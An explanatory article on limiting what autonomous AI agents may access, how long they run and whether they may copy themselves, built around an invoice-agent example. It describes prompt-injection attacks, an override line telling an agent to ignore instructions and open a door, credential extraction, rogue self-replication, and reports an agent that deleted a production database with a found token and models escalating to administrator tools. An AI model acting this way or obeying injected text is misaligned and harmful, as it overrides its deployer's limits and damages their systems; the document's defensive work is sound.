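# Limits on what autonomous software agents may access, how long they may run and whether they may copy themselves

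## What are access, lifespan and copying limits, and why set them in advance?

An autonomous software agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and process documents. An agent's deployer, the organisation that puts it to work, can restrict it before it starts. An access limit determines which data and tools the agent may use, a lifespan limit sets when its authority ends, and a copying limit determines whether it may start other agents or reproduce itself. Access limits are by far the oldest, dating back to the shared computers of the 1960s. Lifespan and copying limits have become urgent because an agent can work for hours without supervision and hand parts of its job to other agents that nobody set up by hand.

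A firm might run an agent to handle its suppliers' invoices. The agent can read one mailbox and the purchase ledger, the firm's record of what it has bought and what it owes. It can draft payments, but a member of staff must release them. Its permission to run lapses after eight hours unless someone renews it, and each digital credential issued under that permission works for ten minutes. The agent may start up to three helper agents, which may not start any of their own, and it may not copy itself.

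### The parts of an agent

Unlike a chatbot or a script with fixed steps, an agent works in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for Australia's industry department, divides the loop into three steps: plan how to make progress, act with the tools available, and observe the outcome. The invoice agent might plan to compare an invoice with the original order, query the ledger, and find that the quantities differ. On the next turn it might search the mailbox for a delivery note. No programmer wrote that sequence, which makes the agent useful for untidy work but also means that nobody can list its actions beforehand.

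Several things make the loop run. The model takes in text and produces text; on its own it cannot open a mailbox. Its weights are the file of numbers that training produced, and anyone with that file and enough hardware can run the model. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that turns its outputs into actions and returns the results. The credentials are tokens that the mail server or ledger checks before carrying out a request. An instance is one running copy of the agent, with its own record of the work so far, and a firm can run many instances of one design.

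*Scaling Managed Agents*, an April 2026 engineering article from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes an early version of its hosted agent service that kept credentials in the same container as the code Claude wrote and ran. To get the credentials, an attacker only had to trick Claude into reading its own environment. The attacker could then use them to open new, unrestricted sessions and give those sessions work. Anthropic's engineers moved the credentials out of reach of the sandbox, the isolated environment where the generated code runs.

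### Access

An agent's access scope is the set of data, tools and operations it may use, and any conditions on their use. The usual rule for setting it is least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) that every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. They added that it leaves investigators fewer programs to check when someone misuses a privilege.

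Limits on what an agent may do matter as much as limits on what data it may reach. Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, recommends in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026) separate permissions for proposing a change and applying it. An infrastructure agent can propose a change, which then goes through the same review as a human engineer's. The invoice agent's permissions separate drafting a payment from releasing it in the same way.

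The deployer writes the rule in advance, and software applies it at each request. Two more of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles apply here: the default should be no access, and the system should check every access for authority. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with cyber security agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, warns that if a system evaluates permissions only when it starts up, an attacker can exploit an old "allow" decision long after the reason for it has gone.

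### Lifespan

"Lifespan" is a slippery word for software, because an agent has several things that can end, and they need not end together.

| What ends | In the invoice agent | What may carry on |
|---|---|---|
| A credential | A token stops working after ten minutes | The process, which can request another token |
| A task | The last invoice in the batch has a draft payment | The process, and any token still in date |
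| A process | The harness stops running on the server | The task, if a new process can pick it up |
| Memory | Someone deletes the notes kept between sessions | Drafts and records already in the firm's systems |

Killing an agent's process does not necessarily stop its task. Anthropic's service keeps the log of events outside the harness, so that when a harness crashes, a new one can read the log and resume from the last event. This is a good design for long jobs, but it also lets work continue after an operator kills the process. Memory can outlast both the process and the task. Anthropic's memory tool lets Claude save material to files for use in later sessions, and anything a hostile document has added to those files may be loaded too. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) examines eleven real attacks, including one on ChatGPT's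 long-term memory.

Persistence is the usual name for operation, memory or access that continues beyond a single task or session. Anyone setting a lifespan limit has to state which of these it ends. Each of the invoice agent's tokens expires after ten minutes, and its lease, meaning its permission to keep running, expires after eight hours. Neither expiry clears the agent's memory, so the firm would need a separate rule for that.

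### Copying

"Copying" covers three acts that differ a great deal in difficulty and in consequence.

An agent may start a sub-agent to do part of its task. Reid and colleagues note that commercial coding agents already do this routinely. The sub-agent normally runs on the same service, and it should have no more authority than the agent that started it. The risks are mainly that sub-agents multiply and that some are left running unsupervised. If each agent may start three others, one agent becomes 13 after two levels and 364 after five. With the invoice agent's limit of one level, the total never exceeds four. Reid and colleagues also describe a failure in which an operator terminates the supervising agent but its sub-agents keep running with nobody watching them.

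An agent can also start another instance of the same service, such as a second invoice agent with its own session and perhaps its own full set of permissions. The agent needs no special skill to do this, only a credential that allows it. This was the danger in Anthropic's early design. A rule that limits sub-agents but not new sessions would not cover it.

Self-replication is a much bigger step, in which the agent sets up a complete working copy of itself on other hardware, including a model to run it. The agent could do this by copying its own weights, if it can access them. Reid and colleagues use the term "rogue replication" for cases where an agent can copy itself, secure computing power and evade shutdown, which produces a population of agents that no deployer agreed to. A deployer keeps control of the machine when an agent starts a sub-agent, but may lose that control when an agent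 replicates itself. A single permission labelled "may create copies" would not distinguish between these cases.

### Why before the agent starts?

The most obvious reason to set limits in advance is that an agent can do damage before a reviewer can step in. In April 2026 a coding agent running on Claude deleted the production database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, and all its backups. The deletion took nine seconds, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), and the outage lasted 30 hours. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that Crane, of PocketOS, blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. The hosting company's interface let a single call erase a storage volume and its backups without confirmation, and broad tokens let the agent reach from one environment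 into another. A token with narrower permissions would have stopped the deletion without anyone having to notice it.

A person could instead approve each action, which gives control in principle but scales badly. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 article from the US standards agency, warns of consent fatigue, in which people who face a stream of requests learn to click "allow" so that the work can go on. Officials disagree about how much human approval to require. At a Washington conference in October 2026, covered in MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight* (2026), an adviser at Customs and Border Protection said that a human must always be in the loop. A security lead at the Department of Agriculture doubted that agencies had the staff for this and preferred tight privileges with continuous monitoring.

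Limits set in advance let a deployer require human approval less often. In a May 2026 account of how it contains Claude, Anthropic argues that people can supervise a tightly contained agent less closely, and can even let a coding agent run unattended. Similarly, the invoice agent queries the ledger without approval, but a person approves every payment. That seems a better use of the person's attention than answering a hundred prompts a day about opening emails.

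Developers also train the model to behave well, but Christodorescu and colleagues point out that training a model never to do something gives only a statistical guarantee, which depends on the inputs and the context. They give the example of a safeguard that correctly refuses 99 per cent of the time. If an attacker sends it a hundred differently worded requests, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63 per cent. Real attackers can do better because they can search for wordings that work.

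Agents are especially vulnerable to this because they read text written by strangers. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material an agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from its principal, the person or organisation it acts for. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text telling the screening system to approve it. Language models have no built-in boundary between instructions and data, so David C thinks it quite possible that no defence will ever remove the problem completely. The article recommends relying more on safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do.

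Such a safeguard works the same way however persuasive the hidden text was. If the invoice agent's token does not cover releasing payments, the payment system refuses the request, whether the model was deceived, mistaken or working as intended. Specialists at Amazon's cloud business and the SANS Institute, a security training body, say in guidance that "the model is never the control," according to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026). They count the system prompt, the standing instructions a deployer gives the model, among the things an attacker can override.

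A boundary set in advance still depends on a guess about what the task will need. Christodorescu and colleagues regard making that guess as an open research problem, because an agent's task is given in plain language and can change midway. The boundary may also have gaps. InfoQ (2026) reports that failures at trust boundaries, and along routes by which data was allowed to leave, led Anthropic to revise its own designs. Thakker notes that a hijacked agent can misuse access it legitimately has, even if its credentials are short-lived or the agent never holds them.

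### What each limit bounds for the invoice agent

Suppose a fraudster emails an invoice with hidden instructions to pay a new bank account, and the agent follows them. The agent can draft the payment but not release it, so the money is lost only if the member of staff misses the change of account. That is still a weakness, but a far smaller one than in a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, where a procurement agent has broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. There, an attacker who compromises one minor tool can alter contracts and approve payments, and the logs look legitimate because a trusted agent took every action.

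The lifespan limit ends access that is no longer needed. A token that leaks into a log file becomes useless within ten minutes, unless something stored beside it can fetch a new one. If the firm changes its accounting system and everyone forgets about the agent, its lease runs out within eight hours. Time limits do little to reduce the damage possible before access expires. Ten minutes is about 67 times as long as the PocketOS deletion took, so a short-lived token with a wide scope is still dangerous.

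Without a limit on copying, an agent told to clear a backlog of 400 invoices quickly might split the work among sub-agents, which might split their shares again, each making its own calls to the ledger until the system slows for everyone. The cap limits the number of instances to four. The ban on self-replication covers a rarer and worse case, in which a copy runs on hardware outside the firm. The firm could still cancel the copy's tokens, but it could not stop the process or enforce the eight-hour lease, and the copy would keep any ledger data it had taken.

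## How is an agent's access defined and enforced?

In the fraud described above, the hidden instructions resulted in a draft payment, and the firm then relied on an employee to notice the new bank account. A tighter access limit can stop the attempt before a payment is drafted. Permission to "use the payment system" is too broad to do this, but the firm can narrow it at four levels.

| Level | What it settles | Rule for the invoice agent |
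|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Which tools appear in the model's list | The list contains "draft payment" and leaves out "release payment" |
| Call | Whether the agent may use a tool at this step | It may draft a payment only once the invoice matches an order |
| Arguments | Which values the call may carry | The payee's account must match the one in the ledger |
| Results | How much data comes back | A ledger query returns one supplier's records |

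Results are the easiest level to forget. *Data Flow Control* (2026) points out that existing mechanisms govern permissions and stored data but not data in use, and proposes that the database itself enforce rules on what may flow into a query's answer. One rule could keep customer A's records out of answers for an agent serving customer B. Another could keep text written by outsiders out of any answer that will go into a prompt, so that a command hidden in a merchant's product description never reaches the model. The design checks one query at a time and leaves rules for a whole run to later work, so an agent could still assemble the full supplier list from many small queries.

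### One request from start to finish

Suppose the agent has matched an invoice for €1,840 from a paper merchant to an open order. The model writes a short structured request that names the tool, "draft payment", and gives the supplier, order number, amount and account. So far this is only text. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that the decision whether to allow the request should be made at this point, just before the text becomes an action.

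The harness sends the request to a policy check, ordinary software that compares it with the firm's rules and approves or rejects it. The check can run inside the harness or on a separate server. NIST points to AuthZEN, a standard interface that programs can use to request these decisions from an outside policy service. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, recommends that services leave these decisions to a dedicated server so that administrators can manage the rules in one place.

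The model cannot enforce access limits itself, even with special training. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, tested SecAlign, which fine-tunes a model to resist injected instructions, in a simulated smart home. They added a line to the owner's request to read messages from guests, telling the agent to ignore its earlier instructions and open the front door. The attack remained practical despite this training. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences of this kind.

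If the request passes the policy check, the harness adds a token, which the model never sees, and sends the request to the payment system. That system verifies that the token came from an issuer it trusts, has not expired, names this service, and covers drafting. An invalid or expired token produces error 401, and a valid token that does not cover drafting produces error 403. Otherwise, the payment system stores the draft and returns a reference number, which the harness adds to the model's input for the next turn.

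The policy check can use the invoice, the order and the proposed account, whereas the payment system may have little information besides the token. Both checks are still worth having, because an attacker who bypasses the harness with a stolen token is limited by what that token allows.

### What a token can express

Most such tokens follow OAuth, a standard that lets a person give one program access to their account with another without sharing a password. An authorisation server issues the token, and the service that holds the data checks it. What the token allows is usually defined by scopes, which are short labels such as "files:read". *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, accepts that scopes are good enough for reading a user's profile, but says they cannot express a request to "transfer an amount of 45 Euros to Merchant A". The invoice firm could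 define one scope for drafting payments and another for releasing them, but it could hardly define one for every combination of supplier and amount.

Rich Authorization Requests add a structured description to the label. The description can specify the type of access, the actions, the service's address, the amount, the currency and the payee's account. The authorisation server has to reject a description with a field it does not recognise, so a misspelt restriction causes an error instead of being ignored.

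A single description in this format grants every combination of the values it lists, so it can grant more access than the firm intends. If the firm lists the actions "read" and "draft" and the data types "ledger" and "payments" together, it grants all four combinations, including drafting ledger entries. To allow only reading the ledger and drafting payments, the firm has to write two separate descriptions.

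A harder problem is that each service defines its own fields. Lodderstedt and colleagues say there is no standard way to compare two descriptions and decide which grants less, which matters when an agent should give a sub-agent narrower authority than its own. Zehavi (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Remediation*, an August draft for the internet's standards body, adds that the standard gives clients no description of the types a service accepts and no common way to recover from a refusal. Detailed grants therefore work better when one firm controls both the agent and the service, as in the invoice agent example, than when an agent meets an unfamiliar service.

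Under audience restriction, a token names the one service it is meant for, and every other service should reject it. Without this restriction, a dishonest service that receives the agent's token could use it to impersonate the agent to the payment system.

Proof of possession limits who can use a token. An ordinary bearer token works for anyone who holds it, like cash. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, set out a way to tie it to its owner:

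1. The client creates a pair of cryptographic keys and keeps the private one.
2. When it asks for a token, it signs the request, and the authorisation server ties the token to the matching public key.
3. With every later request it sends a freshly signed proof containing the time, a unique identifier, the address, the type of request and a fingerprint of the token.
4. The service checks the signature and confirms that the proof, the key and the token belong together.

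A thief who copies the token out of a log file cannot sign the proof needed for the next request. But the signature does not cover the body of the request, so it does not protect the amount or the payee. It also does not help if an attacker can run code inside the client, since that code can sign proofs too. A prompt injection does not require running code in the client, because the deceived agent makes the harmful request itself and its harness signs it as usual.

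### How the Model Context Protocol handles authorisation

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside services. The current version dates from 28 July 2026. Its token rules, set out in *Authorization* (2026), build on OAuth.

*The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) uses the example of a desktop assistant fetching a board presentation from a company's file store. The assistant's first request carries no token, so the file store returns error 401 and a pointer to the authorisation server it trusts. The assistant requests a token from that server, specifying the file store as the audience. Once the user approves the request in a browser, the assistant receives the token and sends it with every later request. If the assistant tries to delete a file with a read-only token, the file store returns error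 403 and identifies the missing scope. The assistant can then request a token with wider scope, which is called step-up authorisation.

Fett and colleagues wrote in 2023 that audience restriction had proved too cumbersome for many deployments, but MCP now requires it for any server that follows its authorisation rules. A companion document, the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), also forbids a server to forward a client's token to another service, so if the file store relies on a storage provider, it must obtain a separate token for that provider. The July version also puts the tool's name in the header of each request. According to Google's *Scaling AI Agent Infrastructure with the MCP Stateless updates*, this helps operators route and govern traffic, and the server rejects any request whose header and body disagree. The server would therefore reject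 a request to release a payment if its header said "draft".

Authorisation is optional in MCP, however, and many operators do without it. Mittelstand Cafe's *MCP-Spezifikation 2026-07-28* reports a May 2026 study in which researchers at Fudan University found 7,973 reachable MCP servers, of which 3,233 (about 41 per cent) offered their tools without authentication. The researchers also examined 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in each. These figures predate the July version of the specification, which tightened several rules but does not protect servers that don't follow them.

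In step-up authorisation, the specification has the client request its earlier scopes along with the new one, so that it keeps the permissions it still needs. Over a long run, the token's permissions can therefore only grow. The invoice agent's authorisation server should set a fixed limit on the agent's scopes and refuse anything above it, however often the agent asks. Dissanayaka makes the related point that OAuth can establish that a grant is valid, but not that the agent should have requested it.

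The approval step also depends on someone being there to approve. Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), the protocol's lead maintainers, acknowledge in *The New MCP Roadmap* that more and more requests come from agents whose user is absent. Their priorities include agent identity and finishing the work on proof of possession. South judges that OAuth works well for agents inside one organisation whose users are present, and less well for highly autonomous ones. The invoice agent stays within the firm but runs unattended, so it meets only the first of South's two conditions for OAuth to work well.

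### The confused deputy

In the invoice fraud, a stranger chose the payee, but every identity check succeeds because the agent is the firm's own, its token is genuine and unexpired, and the request comes from the right machine.

Security engineers call it the confused deputy problem when a program with legitimate authority uses it on behalf of someone who has none. Ji and colleagues give the example of an Android app that lacks permission to see the phone's location but gets the location through the system settings app, which has that permission. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) describes language-model agents as inherently confused deputies, because they act on instructions in ordinary language that may come from an attacker.

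Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation determines whether that party may make it. Surapani and colleagues argue that authorisation for an agent has to draw on two separate histories, one tracing authority from the person who gave the task, through the deployer, to the agent, and the other tracing the content that prompted the action. A mailbox belongs in both, since the agent needs permission to read it and strangers can write to it. If the system checks only the history of authority, a fraudster can email instructions to the agent and have it carry them out with the firm's authority.

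MCP's ban on forwarding tokens prevents one version of the problem, in which a server reuses its caller's authority elsewhere, but it does not help when the model itself is deceived. For the invoice agent, a simple remedy is to compare the proposed account with the one in the ledger, which works no matter who suggested the account. When no trusted record exists, as when an agent writes a free-form email, the system has to track where its information came from.

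### Sandboxes and network allowlists

A sandbox restricts which files a program can open and which addresses it can contact, whatever permissions the program's token grants. Sandboxes usually restrict outgoing traffic with a network allowlist, which lets the program connect only to listed addresses. The invoice agent's list would contain the mail server, the ledger and the payment system. If hidden text causes the agent to try to post the supplier list to an outside website, the sandbox blocks the connection.

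However, an allowlist limits which destinations the agent can reach and doesn't check the data that passes through them. The mail server has to be on the allowlist, so if the agent could send mail as well as read it, the supplier list could leave that way. The firm should therefore remove the agent's permission to send mail, and rely on the allowlist to block destinations the agent never needs.

Sandboxes matter most for agents on a person's own computer, where they may be the only firm limit on access. NIST observes that people often run these agents under their own user accounts, which lets the agents do whatever the users can do. MCP's authorisation rules do not cover tool servers that exchange data directly with a program on the same machine, and these servers take their credentials from their environment. Research by Bühler and colleagues, cited by Surapani and colleagues, found that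 MCP servers frequently run with broad access to the host machine.

Some agents operate a web browser by clicking and typing. Rules about clicks are nearly useless for controlling them, because the same click may open a menu or release a payment. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a sandbox that applies its rules to the messages the browser sends to a website. The sandbox can determine from these messages what a click will do, provided that the website's developers specify what each kind of message means.

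### Four research designs

Researchers have tried several ways of building the policy check, and the designs differ mainly in what the deployer has to get right.

*Progent* (2025) puts a wrapper around each tool. The deployer writes rules that allow or forbid a call depending on its arguments, and sets a fallback for blocked calls. General rules apply to every task, and a language model can add more based on the user's request and revise them as results come in. *AgentGuardian* (2026) notes that such rules are readable and close to ordinary access control, but need not specify the order in which an agent acts. AgentArmor, another design it compares, instead reconstructs a run as if it were a program and checks how its steps depend on one another.

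*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) identifies three weaknesses in Progent. It examines only tool calls, so it doesn't stop attacks that work through the agent's written answer. Its guarantees depend on rules that people write by hand, and people make mistakes even with the checking tools provided. Most worrying, the model can revise the rules during a run, and a hostile tool result may lead it to loosen them. The invoice firm can avoid that risk by keeping the same rules for the whole run, since its task hardly varies. This would be much harder for a general assistant.

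Ji and colleagues use mandatory access control, in which users and programs cannot override a central policy. Their system, SEAgent, attaches fixed labels to every agent, tool and document database. It records the flow of information between them as a graph, and the policy blocks some paths, allows others and refers some to the user. For instance, a path from an untrusted mailbox to a sensitive payment tool could require the user's approval.

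No attack succeeded against SEAgent on InjecAgent and AgentDojo, two standard collections of attacks on agents. On separate benchmarks of ordinary tasks, SEAgent did about as well as an unprotected agent, while IsolateGPT, an earlier design that gives each tool its own isolated model, lost up to 34 per cent in task success. These results are strong, but they assume that the tools come from a trusted supplier and that the agent exceeds its authority only when an attacker prompts it to. A deployer may not be able to make those assumptions. SEAgent is not designed to stop an agent that oversteps through its own error, as happened in the PocketOS deletion.

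The separation of trusted instructions from untrusted data draws on ideas much older than language models. *SPA* (2026) sets out the two classic rules: sensitive data should not reach anyone without permission to see it, and untrusted data should not influence actions that need trustworthy input. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes how designs such as CaMeL and FIDES apply these rules. Each item of data carries a label, and anything derived from a mixture of trusted and untrusted data counts as untrusted. The model that plans the work never reads untrusted text. The system stores that text in a variable, and the planner refers to the variable by name.

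For the invoice agent, text in an email therefore cannot add a step to the plan, but it can still contain a false amount. A strict version of the rule would block every payment, because the amount on an invoice always comes from an outsider. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes the usual solution, endorsement, in which a policy lets less trusted data influence a protected decision under stated conditions. Here the condition could be that the amount matches the order.

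Separation also makes an agent less adaptable. If a supplier writes that the goods will arrive in two deliveries, a planner that cannot read the message cannot change its plan in response. Recent systems are designed to reduce this problem. Prudentia plans around the restrictions from the start, while APPA moves blocked work into isolated branches and recovers under rules set by policy.

One test of this approach is a small case study in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026). The researchers gave an agent a document with hidden instructions to send top-secret data to an outside address, and tested two policies. One ranked data by secrecy level. The other let the agent read everything but blocked outgoing email once both untrusted text and sensitive data had entered its context. The attack failed in all five trials under each policy. Five failures in five attempts is thin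 statistical evidence, since a true attack success rate as high as 45 per cent would still fit within the usual 95 per cent confidence bound. The trials are better read as a demonstration that the rules work as designed, because a fixed rule does not vary between attempts as a model does.

Iyer and Babu's design, Risk-Aware Causal Gating, acts earlier than the others by hiding a tool until the agent needs it. An agent asked to summarise an email does not need tools that send, forward or delete, so they stay off its list. A risky tool appears only if it is necessary to reach the goal and the system already has evidence that its use is authorised, such as a confirmed recipient. An attacker then cannot make the agent use a hidden tool, provided that the platform refuses calls to tools outside the list.

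The design also takes risk into account when choosing between paths to a goal. It scores each path as the number of steps plus λ times the total risk, and chooses the path with the lowest score. A low-risk step adds 0 to the total risk, a medium-risk step 1 and a high-risk step 4. The less risk the deployer will accept, the higher it sets λ. For example, an agent might be able to reach its goal by one high-risk deletion or by three low-risk, read-only steps. The deletion scores 1 + 4λ and the read-only path scores 3, so the design chooses the read-only path when λ is above 0.5. At the default λ of 2, the scores are 9 and 3.

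On the authors' own benchmark, the method eliminated the targeted attacks on high-risk tools without preventing legitimate tasks, and tests with seven commercial and open models showed the same pattern. The defence collapsed when the authors let injected text forge the evidence of authorisation. The authors also state that the method does not stop bad arguments in a call the agent is entitled to make. The invoice fraud is such a case, because the agent is allowed to draft a payment and only the account number is wrong.

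Hiding the release tool from the invoice agent is worthwhile, but a rule on tool arguments provides most of the protection. Fully separating trusted from untrusted data would be justified if the agent also had to write to suppliers.

### A policy for the invoice agent

A short policy might read as follows. Everything it does not mention is off limits.

```
default           deny

mailbox.read      allow if mailbox = invoices

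ledger.read       allow if supplier = supplier on the current invoice
                  return orders, amounts and account on file
                  return at most 20 rows

payment.draft     allow if account = account on file for that supplier
                  and amount <= balance left on the order
                  otherwise refuse and send the invoice to a person

payment.release   forbid

network           allow mail server, ledger, payment system
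                  otherwise drop the connection
```

For the paper merchant's invoice, the order has a balance of €1,840, and the ledger gives an account ending in 118. The agent proposes a draft of €1,840 to that account. Both conditions hold, so the harness attaches the token, the payment system verifies it, and the draft joins the queue for a member of staff to release.

Now suppose the invoice contains hidden text saying that the merchant has changed banks, and the agent proposes paying the same amount to an account ending in 902. The amount passes the check but the account doesn't, so the harness never attaches a token, the payment system never receives the request, and the invoice goes to a person. The same would happen if the merchant really had changed banks. Somebody would then have to make a phone call, which the firm would probably want anyway.

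The result depends on the ledger being correct. The agent cannot alter it, but if suppliers can edit their own bank details through a website, a fraudster could change the record first and then send an ordinary invoice, which the policy would approve. Iyer and Babu found the same weakness when injected text could forge an authorisation.

The policy also has a gap that neither test reveals. If the ledger reduces the balance only when someone releases a payment, the agent could draft three payments of €1,840 against a single €1,840 order, and each would pass, for a total of €5,520. Surapani and colleagues name limits on such accumulated effects as one of the main unsolved problems in authorising agents. Here the firm can also subtract unreleased drafts from the balance, but the policy check then has to keep a running count shared by the agent and its sub-agents.

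## How much access does an agent need, and can that be known beforehand?

The invoice agent's policy is short because the agent does the same job every day. A general assistant gets a different task each time, and its steps depend on what it finds along the way. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a service that stores software projects in repositories. To summarise the open issues in one repository, the assistant needs two read-only tools. The next task is to fix a failing build, which means writing code, and the one after that may involve another repository. A single access token broad enough for all three tasks gives the assistant about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the user can access.

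Permissions broad enough for every task are broader than most tasks need. Excess permissions were common long before agents. Parkinson and colleagues cite one analysis that found cloud accounts used only 1 per cent of their permissions, and another that found 99.8 per cent of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more permissions than they needed.

### Measuring what a task needs

A deployer can test whether an agent needs a given permission for a single task. *Aletheia* (2026) runs a coding agent twice on the same task, once with every permission requested in its rules and once with one permission removed. Both runs use the same starting project and functional tests. If the restricted run passes, the agent can complete the task without that permission, perhaps by trying another method after being refused. Because agents vary from run to run, one pass is weaker evidence than it would be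 for an ordinary program.

*PRISM* (2026) uses trial runs to set permissions for new agents, which have no work history. It groups the runs into a few roles, each with only the permissions its tasks seem to need, and a router then assigns each new task to a role based on the task's description. The roles had 78.3 per cent fewer permissions than full access, and a compromised agent's reach fell to 15.9 per cent of its reach under full access. Agents completed 78.2 per cent of their tasks under these roles, although some of the failures might have happened with full access too.

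Some tasks have no single smallest set of permissions. The invoice agent could check whether goods had arrived by searching the mailbox or by reading the warehouse records. Neither permission includes the other, so least privilege doesn't settle which to grant. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) found such ties in about 30 to 33 per cent of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's office services, and in 3.2 per cent of tasks on Google's. Risk ratings often fail to break the tie. Microsoft's scale gives the same level to a grant that reaches 355 endpoints, or points of access, and one that reaches 11. The deployer then has to decide which data it would rather expose.

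Models are also unreliable at working out their own permissions. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* tested models on 120 tasks in which they had to specify, before starting, which files an agent could read, write or execute. According to *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), even leading models left out access the task required and included access it didn't need.

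### What agents do with spare access

Excess permissions would matter less if agents did not use them. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, using 11 models in 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario offered three low-privilege and three high-privilege tools, any of which could complete the task alone. Two AI judges and human reviewers checked this to rule out a legitimate reason for choosing a more powerful tool. The first call to each low-privilege tool failed with a temporary error, such as a lost connection, but a second call would have worked. The high-privilege tools worked on the first call.

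In one scenario the model had to enrol a student in a biology course. When the ordinary enrolment tool returned an error, the model switched to an administrator's tool that forced the entry through without the usual checks. It had not retried the first tool or tried the two other ordinary ones.

Six of the 11 models used a high-privilege tool too early in more than 30 per cent of scenarios. The rate was 64.9 per cent for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10 per cent for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Such use was much more common after errors. GPT-5.2 went straight to a high-privilege tool in five scenarios, but switched to one in 13 scenarios after trying a single low-privilege tool and in 35 after trying two.

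General safety training did not reliably help. It cut one Qwen model's score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9 to 6.7 per cent, but the model's over-privileged tool use rose from 50.4 to 60.7 per cent. Prompts telling models to prefer minimal privileges and retry before escalating did help, though less so once tools started failing. Training aimed at the problem worked better. It began with fine-tuning on examples of good tool choice, then rewarded models for finishing with low-privilege tools and penalised early escalation. Qwen3-8B's rate of over-privileged tool use fell to 27 per cent, with almost no loss on general tests. This is a big improvement, but a deployer could hardly rely on a model that still overreaches in more than a quarter of scenarios.

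These rates may not carry over to real work, where tools are seldom interchangeable and a task may need the more powerful one. But they suggest a problem with basing permissions on activity logs, a common way to trim excess access. If an agent uses powerful tools unnecessarily, its log will show more access than it needs.

### The PocketOS deletion

At PocketOS, the agent used access that the firm didn't know it had given. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, says the agent was doing routine work in a test environment on 24 April 2026 when it ran into mismatched credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, using a token it found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed its holder to delete production data at Railway, the hosting company. The agent's standing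 instructions prohibited destructive commands that nobody had asked for.

Crane complains that Railway's tokens could not be restricted by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies for Railway that tokens could be limited to a single environment, but concedes that the process for creating one didn't make this option obvious. If the domains belonged to the production system, a token limited to that system could still have deleted its data. PocketOS needed a token that could only change domains, but Railway's ordinary tokens could be limited only by where they applied.

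Railway later recovered the data, and it now delays all deletions by 48 hours so that customers can undo them. The delay protects customers even when nobody has narrowed a token that grants far too much access.

### Asking a person each time

A deployer unsure of the right scope can start with a narrow one and have the agent ask before going further, but this risks the consent fatigue that NIST warns of. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a March 2026 Anthropic engineering article by John Hughes, reports that Claude Code users approved 93 per cent of permission prompts, a figure Parkinson and colleagues cite. By August the figure was 97 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

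A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, since a perfect reviewer will approve 97 of every 100 commands if 97 are harmless. An experiment by Anthropic provides better evidence. It had 1,053 paid testers work with the coding agent and replaced one prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. An automated check called auto mode, which uses a model to review each action, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

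Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had less to lose than real users because they were working on code that wasn't theirs. These limitations don't easily explain the decline over a session, which also matters for the invoice firm. The employee who releases payments sees one legitimate draft after another and may be slow to notice a fraudulent one, so the automatic check on the supplier's account is valuable partly because it isn't affected by fatigue.

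Repeated permission prompts also lead users to grant broader access. As of June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule to allow certain commands without asking, and the share was rising by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules allowed any program written in a language such as Python, which comes close to allowing everything. The rules reduce interruptions, but they remain in force after the task they were written for ends.

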